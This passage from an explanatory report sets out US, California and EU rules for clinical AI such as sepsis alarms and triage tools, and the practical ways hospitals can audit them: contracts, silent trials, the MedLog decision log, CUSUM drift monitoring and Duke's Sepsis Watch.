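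Urgency makes the fourth condition harder to meet. In 2022 the FDA considered urgency under the third condition, and its examples of devices included software that detects a life-threatening medical condition such as sepsis and alerts staff. The current guidance, issued in January 2026 and reissued on 29 January, considers urgency under the fourth. A nurse who has to act at once has no time to review the basis of an alert, however well it is explained, and so is likely to rely on the alert.

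Under this reasoning, an alarm for immediate treatment in an emergency department is a device. A vendor could reply that its alarm predicts sepsis hours in advance, which leaves staff time to check the chart. The four-site study of Epic's second version partly supports this, because correct alerts typically came more than an hour before doctors first ordered tests or treatment for sepsis. The argument is weaker for patients who, like the 74-year-old woman, may already have sepsis when they arrive.

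### Why sepsis alarms have run without clearance

Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's sepsis alarm for years without FDA clearance, partly because of timing. Epic released the first version in 2018, four years before the FDA's final guidance named sepsis alerts as an example of a device. By then many hospitals depended on the software, and suddenly requiring clearance could have forced them to switch it off.

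The system also relies on vendors to classify their own products. A company that believes its software is exempt can sell it without asking the FDA, which may learn of the product only through a complaint or a petition. The guidance is not legally binding, so if the FDA challenged an alarm, the vendor could argue in court that the alarm met the four conditions in the law, whatever the guidance recommended.

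Hospitals developed some of the best-known alarms themselves, including Sepsis Watch, which Duke built for its own patients. The FDA has traditionally paid much less attention to software that hospitals develop for their own use than to products that companies sell. A hospital's own developers can inspect such a model, but regulators may not have examined it.

None of this shows that the uncleared alarms are unsafe. The FDA might have cleared Epic's first version, perhaps with a warning about its low sensitivity. But it would probably have required the company to submit test results, and hospitals could have read a public summary before switching the alarm on. Instead, they waited three years for the University of Michigan's study.

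### What a cleared product's public summary contains

The FDA has shown that it can review a sepsis tool. In April 2024 it authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, which combines vital signs with laboratory results to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis. Because no similar device was on the market, Prenosis used the De Novo route, for which the FDA publishes a summary of its decision. The FDA authorised the tool for adults whom a clinician already suspects of having sepsis, so a hospital can learn that, unlike Epic's alarm, it is not meant to monitor every patient in the waiting room.

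Most AI devices go through a process called 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The company usually writes the public summary, which names the older product, describes the new one and its intended use, and briefly reports any tests the company relied on. Instead of providing a summary, a company can promise to send its safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks, with trade secrets and patient details removed.

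Public summaries vary a great deal in how much they disclose. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Wu and colleagues examined the public documents for 130 AI devices. The documents for 59 devices did not give the number of patients or images in the test, and those for only 17 reported that the company had considered how performance differed between demographic groups. FDA staff may have seen more detailed results for some devices, but a hospital could not find them in the public documents.

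Even in a good summary, any reported positive predictive value (PPV) depends on how common sepsis was in the company's test. A hospital therefore has to recalculate it from the published sensitivity and specificity, using the sepsis rate among its own patients, and can confirm the result only with a local test.

A summary also describes the product as it was when the FDA reviewed it. A company normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. But if the FDA has approved a plan for future changes, the company can retrain or adjust its model within that plan without applying again. A hospital should check whether the summary mentions such a plan, because the version it installs may differ from the one in the published test.

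### The federal duty to look for discrimination

The non-discrimination rule, the other safeguard that ONC mentioned, puts the duty on hospitals. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which include almost every American hospital. In 2024 HHS issued a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", from flowcharts to AI. It covers sepsis alarms and triage software whether or not the FDA considers them devices.

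Since 1 May 2025, a hospital has had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. It must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. These duties apply to a sepsis alarm that uses age as an input. The hospital can keep using the alarm, since age affects the risk of sepsis, but it might compare missed cases and false alarms between older and younger patients and adjust how staff respond to them.

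The hospital can identify the inputs only if someone tells it what they are. HTI-1 required record vendors to disclose them, but the non-discrimination rule does not require vendors to disclose anything. When HTI-5 takes effect, hospitals will still have to look for these inputs but will no longer have the standard document that listed them.

HHS has said that when judging whether a hospital made reasonable efforts, it may consider the hospital's size, what the developer told the hospital and whether the hospital has a process for evaluating tools. This protects a small hospital that asked its vendor for information and was refused. A hospital that never asked has a weaker defence, because HHS suggests requesting information from the developer as one of the steps to take.

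A list of inputs would not reveal every form of discrimination. An alarm may use insurance type or the number of earlier visits, which can differ between racial groups even though neither measures race. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a tool, but the hospital would have to compare results between groups of patients to notice the problem.

### California's health AI laws

California has added its own duties, most of which concern patients, insurers or the public. Under Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, a hospital or doctor's office that uses generative AI to write messages to patients about their health must disclose this and explain how to reach a person. The duty does not apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The law could cover an automated message that tells the 74-year-old woman how to look after her hip at home. It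 does not cover a sepsis score shown only to staff, because that is not a message to a patient.

Senate Bill 1120, which took effect at the same time, regulates health insurers that use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary. Only a doctor or another qualified professional may refuse care on those grounds. The insurer must also review the tool's performance periodically and let state regulators inspect it. Of the California laws discussed here, this one comes closest to giving someone outside the company a right to audit an algorithm, but it covers only insurers' tools and only the state can inspect them.

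Two more laws took effect in January 2026. Assembly Bill 489 prohibits AI products from using titles or phrases that suggest a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a general summary of their training data. It covers systems in many fields, including the chatbots that emergency doctors consult, but not a conventional sepsis model, which generates a score rather than text or images.

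The training-data summaries are of limited use to an emergency department. A hospital that knows a chatbot was trained on public websites and licensed books still doesn't know whether the chatbot underestimates the urgency of stroke symptoms. It would learn far more by testing the chatbot on realistic cases.

### Which emergency systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists some of the uses that qualify a system as high-risk. Those in point 5 include evaluating and classifying emergency calls, dispatching emergency services or setting their priority, and triaging emergency patients. This point would probably cover software like the cardiac arrest model in Copenhagen and tools that recommend a triage level to a nurse.

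The Act allows some exceptions for listed systems that do not pose a significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. A program that converts a nurse's notes into a standard format might qualify, but a vendor would struggle to claim the exception for software that recommends how long a patient can safely wait.

Most sepsis alarms would be high-risk under a different provision of the Act, which covers AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if European device law requires an outside body to assess it. That law generally requires such an assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and building an alarm into a larger record system does not exempt it. Under American law, by contrast, the vendor of a similar alarm can argue that staff are able to review its basis.

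### What vendors and hospitals must do under the Act

The vendor, which the Act calls the provider, must supply instructions that hospital staff can understand. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to assess it, when the system may become unsafe, and how staff should oversee it. Where appropriate, they must also report performance for particular groups of patients and describe the training and test data. The phrase "where appropriate" is open to dispute, but a vendor could hardly justify omitting a sepsis alarm's performance for older patients.

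The instructions resemble the American label, but European law makes them a condition of selling the product, and regulators can check them against the vendor's own files. Regulators, unlike hospitals, have the right to demand technical documentation, training data and, if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient, source code. An American vendor that sells the same alarm in Europe will have to write the instructions, so an American hospital could reasonably ask for a copy.

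High-risk systems must also record events automatically while they run. These records must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act does not list every field that a sepsis alarm should store. A vendor might record each alert but not the inputs behind it, although a case review needs both.

The hospital, as the deployer, has to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, or longer if another law requires it. But a family may take a year to find a lawyer, and claims under the EU's product liability rules can come years after the harm. A hospital that deletes its logs as soon as the AI Act allows may no longer be able to reconstruct the decision.

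Vendors must design their systems so that people can understand the system's limits, recognise malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias and override the output. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority. They must use the system according to its instructions, monitor it, check that any input data they control are suitable, and tell the vendor and the authorities about serious incidents. A hospital must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health or safety.

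These duties give hospitals good reason to monitor their alarms, but naming someone to oversee a system does not ensure they will notice its errors. In the trial in Pakistan, flawed advice lowered scores even among doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically. A nurse with six other patients may have the authority to override an alarm but no time to work out whether to do so.

Patients have additional rights when a system is on the Annex III list. Hospitals must tell them that the system helps make decisions about them. A person who suffers a significant adverse effect from such a decision can ask the hospital for a clear explanation of the AI's part in it. Public hospitals, and private ones that provide public services, must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first using the system. These duties apply to a triage tool but not to a sepsis alarm that is high-risk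 only because it is a medical device, even though both may affect the same patient.

### When the European duties begin

An amendment in 2026 delayed the EU's duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A sepsis alarm that counts as high-risk through device law falls under the 2028 date.

A tool that recommends a triage level may be a medical device, but it is on the Annex III list either way, so its vendor would be wise to prepare for December 2027. If a European hospital bought a product such as KATE, which supports triage and flags sepsis, the same question would arise about whether it belongs to both categories.

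The duties generally apply to a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. A hospital could therefore run an old alarm next to a new one and receive full instructions only for the new one.

The rules for medical devices may also change before they take effect. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, where most of the high-risk duties would not apply to them directly. It argued that relying mainly on device law would avoid duplicate requirements. If the EU adopts this change, a hospital's right to information about a sepsis alarm would depend largely on device law and any AI requirements the EU adds to it. Triage tools would remain on the Annex III list.

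European device law requires vendors to provide instructions, monitor safety and have evidence of clinical performance. But they must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class. For a sepsis alarm in a lower class, a hospital may have nothing comparable to an FDA summary to read before it contacts the vendor.

### The rules compared

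| Rule | Who must provide what, and to whom | When | Does it reach a sepsis alarm in a record system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTI-1 (US) | Vendors of certified records: 31 source attributes, to users; a summary of risk management, to the public | 1 January 2025 to 27 December 2026 | Yes, if the record vendor supplies the alarm |
| HTI-5 (US) | Ends the HTI-1 duties above | From 28 December 2026 | Yes; the federal label becomes voluntary |
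| Device law (US) | Device makers: evidence, to the FDA; usually a summary, to the public | In force; current guidance from January 2026 | Probably, if the alarm supports urgent decisions, but many have run without clearance |
| Section 1557 (US) | No disclosure by vendors; hospitals must look for protected characteristics among inputs and reduce the risk of discrimination | From 1 May 2025 | Yes, but the duty falls on the hospital |
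| AB 3030 (California) | Health care providers: notice of AI-written clinical messages, to patients | From 1 January 2025 | No |
| SB 1120 (California) | Health insurers: access to their AI tools, to state regulators | From 1 January 2025 | No |
| AB 2013 (California) | Developers of generative AI: a summary of training data, to the public | From 1 January 2026 | No, unless the alarm uses generative AI |
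| AI Act, Annex III (EU) | Vendors: instructions and logging, to hospitals; hospitals: notice and, on request, explanations, to patients | From 2 December 2027 | Only if the alarm also serves as a triage system |
| AI Act, medical devices (EU) | Vendors: instructions and logging, to hospitals; technical files, to regulators | From 2 August 2028 | Yes, if device law requires an outside assessment |

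## What can a hospital do to keep a system auditable?

American law gives a hospital few rights to information about the AI systems it buys, so what it can learn about a sepsis alarm depends mostly on its contract, its records and its own tests. Most US hospitals that use predictive models report testing at least some of them, but independent hospitals are much less likely to do so than hospitals in larger health systems.

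### How many hospitals test their models

Paige Nong and colleagues analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's annual technology survey for 2023. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Of those that did, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, Healthcare Dive reports.

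Federal researchers have since added the 2024 answers, and the table uses their figures from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). The rows on testing cover only hospitals that use predictive AI.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Use predictive AI | 66% | 71% |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
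| Tested at least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested at least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Monitor all or most models after installation | Not asked | 58% |

Nong's 44% matches the share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models for bias in 2023, so press reports that fewer than half of hospitals check for bias probably leave out hospitals that check only some of their models.

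In 2024, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones. Among those users, 76% of the system hospitals and 41% of the independent ones had tested their models for accuracy, apparently counting only hospitals that tested all or most of them. One team can test a model for every hospital in a system, which may explain part of the difference. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that Nong's team found more local testing at hospitals with higher margins and at those that built their own models.

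These figures don't measure the quality of the tests. A hospital that checked 50 records and one that ran a silent trial on 20,000 visits could give the same answer. About half of the hospitals responded in 2024, and 15% of those using predictive AI did not know whether anyone had tested its accuracy. The American Hospital Association (2026) has kept its AI questions in this year's survey, so newer figures should follow.

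### What to ask for in the contract

A hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs. Five terms would remove many of the obstacles to a later audit.

| Term | What it allows the hospital to do |
|---|---|
| The right to test the system and publish the results | Warn other hospitals about a fault and learn from their tests |
| Documentation of everything on the former federal label, updated with each version | Decide which patients to test first, and check for inputs such as race |
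| Advance notice of updates, with a version number and a list of changes | Test the new version before it affects care |
| Export of every score with its inputs, time and version | Count missed cases, and keep the evidence after changing vendors |
| Indemnity that follows control | Avoid paying for a fault that only the vendor could have fixed |

Small differences in contract wording matter. The export has to include scores that set off no alert. Notice on the day of an update is nearly useless unless the hospital can keep using the old version while it tests the new one. An indemnity clause could make the vendor cover losses caused by the formula and the hospital cover losses caused by its own threshold, but the contract must also require the vendor to hand over its records after a serious incident. Without them, nobody may be able to tell whether the formula or the threshold was at fault.

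The contract should also list each of the label's 31 items. If it only requires the vendor to meet federal certification rules, the hospital will lose its right to the label when HTI-5 removes those requirements. The National Law Review advises developers to check what their customer contracts still require of them.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the nonprofit Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It advises hospitals to ask how the vendor tested its product, how it checked for bias, and whether it will tune or validate the product on representative patients. It also recommends agreeing on who will monitor the system and how the vendor will report updates. But the audit rights it recommends concern only how the vendor handles patient data. The guidance does not cover indemnity or the right to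 publish test results, so a hospital could follow it and still sign a contract that forbids warning others.

A small hospital may not get these terms from a large vendor on its own. It has a better chance if it negotiates together with other customers.

### Setting a pass mark before the silent trial

Before the system goes live, the hospital runs a silent trial. It should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results, because people who have worked on a project for months may talk themselves into accepting a poor result.

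For example, a hospital might require a sepsis alarm to flag at least half of patients with sepsis before a doctor orders antibiotics. It should also decide beforehand whether the alarm passes if the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity extends below 50%. With 369 sepsis cases, a measured sensitivity of 56% has an interval of about 51% to 61%, which is entirely above 50%, but a measured sensitivity of 54% has an interval of about 49% to 59%.

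A hospital also needs to limit the number of alerts. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina ran its own alarm, Sepsis Watch, silently for three months before launching it in November 2018. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues report in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that clinical leaders and the project team agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. To check the threshold, the leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay, with instructions to call the treating team if a patient needed immediate help. Other hospitals could copy the rule about calling the treating team, since an alert hidden from that team may concern a patient whose sepsis nobody has noticed.

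### A decision log, field by field

Once the alarm is live, the hospital needs a decision log. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format called MedLog, with one record for each time a model runs. The table shows its nine fields with invented entries for the 74-year-old woman who arrived with a fever, got a score of 11 and later died.

| Field | Sample entry |
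|---|---|
| Header | Event 48213; inputs read at 14:30:01, model run at 14:30:02; MedLog version 1 |
| Model | Sepsis model, version 2.4; local threshold 25 |
| User | Automatic job that runs every 15 minutes; triage nurse opened the chart at 14:34 |
| Target | The woman's patient number |
| Inputs | Age 74; breathing rate 24; temperature 37.0 °C (default, no reading received); no lactate result |
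| Internal artifacts | Contribution of each input to the score, if the vendor supplies it |
| Output | Score 11, no alert |
| Outcomes (added later) | Antibiotics at 17:20; sepsis confirmed; died two days later |
| Feedback (added later) | Nurse's comment: "looked sicker than her score" |

The inputs reveal a fault that is not visible in the chart. The nurse recorded a fever, but the reading never reached the model, and the software substituted a normal temperature. A reviewer with only the chart and the score might have blamed the model or the nurse. With the log, the reviewer can search for other patients with the same default value and ask the vendor to rerun the case with the recorded temperature. If the score then passes 25, the missing reading explains why the alarm did not go off.

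MedLog saves the first five fields of each record when the model starts, so a record exists even if the model then crashes, and adds the outcome when it becomes known. To save space, a record can point to data stored elsewhere instead of copying it, but this works only if the hospital never overwrites the original values. The logs need strict access controls, because they contain patients' data and show how individual clinicians behaved.

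Noori and colleagues tried MedLog in four places, none of them an emergency department. The most useful results came from an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, where a model called BEACON predicts failure of the circulation or breathing. Doctors had complained about alarms that came just after admission. In the log of 212 admissions, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, so the unit stopped sending those alarms to doctors. An emergency department should be wary of copying this, since a patient in the waiting room may have no doctor nearby in the first hour.

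The log also revealed a fault that the doctors could not see. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was under two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model apparently treated the lack of recent tests as a sign that doctors were not worried. Researchers had checked for this problem before launch and found only a small effect, but they had excluded times when lactate or blood pressure readings were missing, which is when the fault appears.

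This is good evidence that a log can reveal faults, but not that patients do better as a result. Employees of Epic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind co-wrote the paper, and one of the four logged models was Epic's model for predicting missed appointments. That model's AUROC was 0.646 and fell by up to 0.084 in severe weather. These results are unflattering, so there is little sign that Epic's involvement softened them.

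### Monitoring for drift

Drift, a change in performance over time, can come from changes in patients, staff habits or data. Checking the model's inputs and outputs is the quickest way to look for it, because it does not require waiting for outcomes. Duke's team built a page that displays daily and weekly counts and averages for both. If temperatures began arriving in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, the daily average would jump from about 37 to about 99.

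Slow declines are harder to spot. A department with 60,000 visits a year sees about 100 sepsis cases a month if 2% of patients have it. Chance alone then makes a sensitivity of 60% vary with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so one bad month means little. A method called CUSUM (cumulative sum) adds up the monthly shortfalls:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (60 − xₜ) − 2.5)

Here xₜ is the sensitivity in month t, and S starts at zero. Subtracting 2.5, which is half a standard deviation, stops small dips from building up. The method gives a warning when S passes 20, which is four standard deviations.

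| Month | Sensitivity | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 52% | 7 |
| 3 | 54% | 10.5 |
| 4 | 51% | 17 |
| 5 | 52% | 22.5 |

No month is more than 9 points below the baseline, which could be chance, but five in a row trigger a warning.

The Bern researchers used CUSUM with the same settings to track the gap in BEACON's accuracy between men and women. It briefly passed the warning level in February 2026, then fell back, and they attribute the spike to small numbers of patients. They had estimated the normal variation from only two 18-day periods, too few to set a reliable limit. A hospital needs a longer baseline to avoid wasting time on false warnings or missing real ones.

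### Who can switch it off, and what happens after an update

A warning is useful only if somebody has to act on it. In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals using predictive AI said more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. Several reviewers may catch more faults, but each may assume another is watching. One named person should receive the warnings and have authority to switch the system off without waiting for a committee or the vendor.

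That person also needs a plan for what staff will do without the alarm. A hospital that depends on a faulty alarm will hesitate to switch it off unless it has an alternative ready, such as a checklist at triage.

After an update, the hospital repeats the test. It can save time by running the old and new versions on the same patients. Suppose 369 of them have sepsis, and the old version flags 221 (60%) and the new one 209 (57%). If the hospital had tested each version on a separate group of this size, it could not reliably tell those rates apart. With the same patients, it can see that only the old version flagged 20 of them and only the new one flagged 8. If the versions were equally sensitive, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Doctors can also read the records of those 28 patients to see what they have in common.

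### Building an alarm: Sepsis Watch

A hospital can avoid many of these negotiations by building its own system. Duke began work on Sepsis Watch in 2016, after an earlier alert system had overwhelmed staff without improving outcomes. The system's neural network calculates each emergency patient's risk of sepsis every hour from vital signs, laboratory results, medical history and treatment. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team follows the scores on a tablet and phones the emergency doctor about high-risk patients. The doctor decides whether to treat for sepsis.

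Sendak and colleagues estimate that the project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, roughly four people working full-time for a year, not counting the students and trainees who helped. Duke ran the software on its own servers, and the team had to build the connections to Epic's record system and the tools to monitor them. A committee of nurses, doctors and administrators approved changes.

Managers wanted statistics, but the team learned that accuracy figures alone did not win the trust of doctors and nurses, who wanted to see individual cases. The team also fixed a communication problem by having the rapid response nurse call the patient's own nurse directly, instead of relying on the nurse in charge of intake to pass the message on. It avoided the term "artificial intelligence" in everything it told staff. This may have made the tool easier to accept, but staff who don't know that they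 are using AI have less reason to watch for automation bias.

The model was hard to understand even though Duke built it, because Duke's clinical leaders prioritized better predictions over interpretability. Its inputs included antibiotics and lactate tests, so the alarm could reflect what doctors already suspected, as Epic's first model did. But unlike hospitals using Epic's model, Duke's team knew the inputs, published them and could remove any of them.

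The paper does not show that Sepsis Watch helped patients. Before the launch, 51% of the emergency department's sepsis patients received antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours, and the team planned to compare this with the percentage after the launch. Duke also has a financial interest, since slides from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (2020) list its sepsis score as commercially licensed.

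### The Model Facts label

Duke also gave its clinicians a one-page summary of each model, based on food and drug labels. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) calls it a "Model Facts" label. According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, the label gives the model's name, version and location, how the model calculates risk, how well it performed, and its proper uses.

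The warnings on a model's label may be its most useful part. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* describes an early label for a model that predicts death in hospital. The label warns doctors against using the model to decide who gets an intensive care bed, because a low predicted risk may reflect intensive treatment, as in the asthma case.

Clinicians interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted the information on a label to appear inside the software and in statistical terms they already knew, because doctors may otherwise ignore it.

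### Running an open-weight model on the hospital's own servers

A hospital can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights, and run it on its own computers instead of buying a sealed product or building a model itself. No vendor can then change the model without the hospital's knowledge. The hospital can also log every question and answer, and test the model on patient records that it is not allowed to send to an outside company.

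A hospital can also repeat questions as often as it likes to see how much the answers vary. In MedLog's San Diego pilot, a language model read patients' notes to report on the quality of sepsis care. Repeated answers to the same question agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 86.4% when the question was about signs of infection. Consistent answers can still be wrong, but a hospital can use disagreement to find questions that a person should check.

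Having the weights does not make a large model understandable, and the developer may not have disclosed its training data. The hospital also has to handle security, repairs and updates, and it may lose some accuracy. In the Boston test of Decision2Care, the two open-weight models used for comparison did somewhat worse than the closed Claude Sonnet 5. A small model does not need expensive hardware. A hospital in Vietnam ran its tetanus alarm, another of the MedLog pilots, on a laptop.

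| | What the hospital can see | What stays opaque | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought product with the contract terms above | Scores, inputs, versions and documentation | The formula and the training records | Mostly the vendor |
| Own model, such as Sepsis Watch | Code, weights, training data and all results | How a complex model combines its inputs | The hospital |
| Open-weight model run locally | Weights, version, and every question and answer | How the model produces an answer, and often its training data | The hospital |

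### Hospitals without the staff or the patients

Most hospitals cannot do what Duke did, and many will struggle with a silent trial. Even developers who want to test their tools have trouble finding a site. *The Potential and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in the Emergency Department* (Glauser, 2025) describes the experience of Kerstin de Wit, a professor of emergency medicine in Canada who built a tool that flags patients who may have a blood clot in the lungs. Her team had tested it on old records but could not find a hospital willing to commit the technical staff for a live test.

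Small hospitals also see too few patients to measure an alarm's sensitivity quickly on their own. A department with 10,000 visits a year and sepsis in 2% of them has 200 cases a year, so it would need about 22 months to measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. Ten such departments running the same version could pool their cases and do it in just over two months.

Hospitals could avoid sharing patient records by each running the same database query and sending only four totals: true alarms, false alarms, missed cases and patients correctly left unflagged. Otherwise, the paperwork can be heavy. Alun Ackery, a Toronto emergency doctor whose team is testing a head-injury tool at 12 Ontario hospitals, told Glauser that researchers often need a separate data-sharing agreement with each site.

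A pooled result can also obscure failures at individual hospitals, because the same threshold can catch different shares of cases at different sites, as with Epic's second sepsis model. Each hospital should still count its own alerts for a few weeks and check that the model receives the right data. A small department with access to the scores can do both.

An outside assurance laboratory, which tests AI systems for other organisations, could supply the statisticians that a hospital lacks. It could also keep its test cases secret from vendors. But if it tested the software on its own data, it would not discover that one hospital's record system sends temperatures in the wrong unit. It would also have a reason to be lenient if vendors chose and paid it.

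The same problem arises when a vendor monitors its own product. The Joint Commission and CHAI accept vendor dashboards as one source of help with monitoring, which is reasonable for a hospital with no analyst. But the results depend heavily on the counting method, so the hospital should know which method the dashboard uses and be able to check its results against the raw scores.

The Joint Commission and CHAI could spread good practice widely. When they announced their partnership, the Joint Commission (2025) said it aimed to reach more than 80% of American health care organisations. Technology companies helped CHAI develop its best practices, so vendors have had a say in what hospitals should expect of them. The guidance favours voluntary, confidential reporting of AI incidents, partly to avoid regulation that might hold back innovation. Vendors would also benefit from this approach, although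 confidentiality may make hospitals more willing to report.

In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for hospitals in responsible AI use, covering governance, data management, bias, monitoring and staff training (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). CHAI published matching playbooks, including one on managing outside suppliers (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) points out that the programme does not evaluate individual products or whether a hospital uses them for a suitable purpose. A certified hospital could therefore still run a sepsis alarm that misses most cases. It is too early to know whether certified hospitals find such faults sooner than others.
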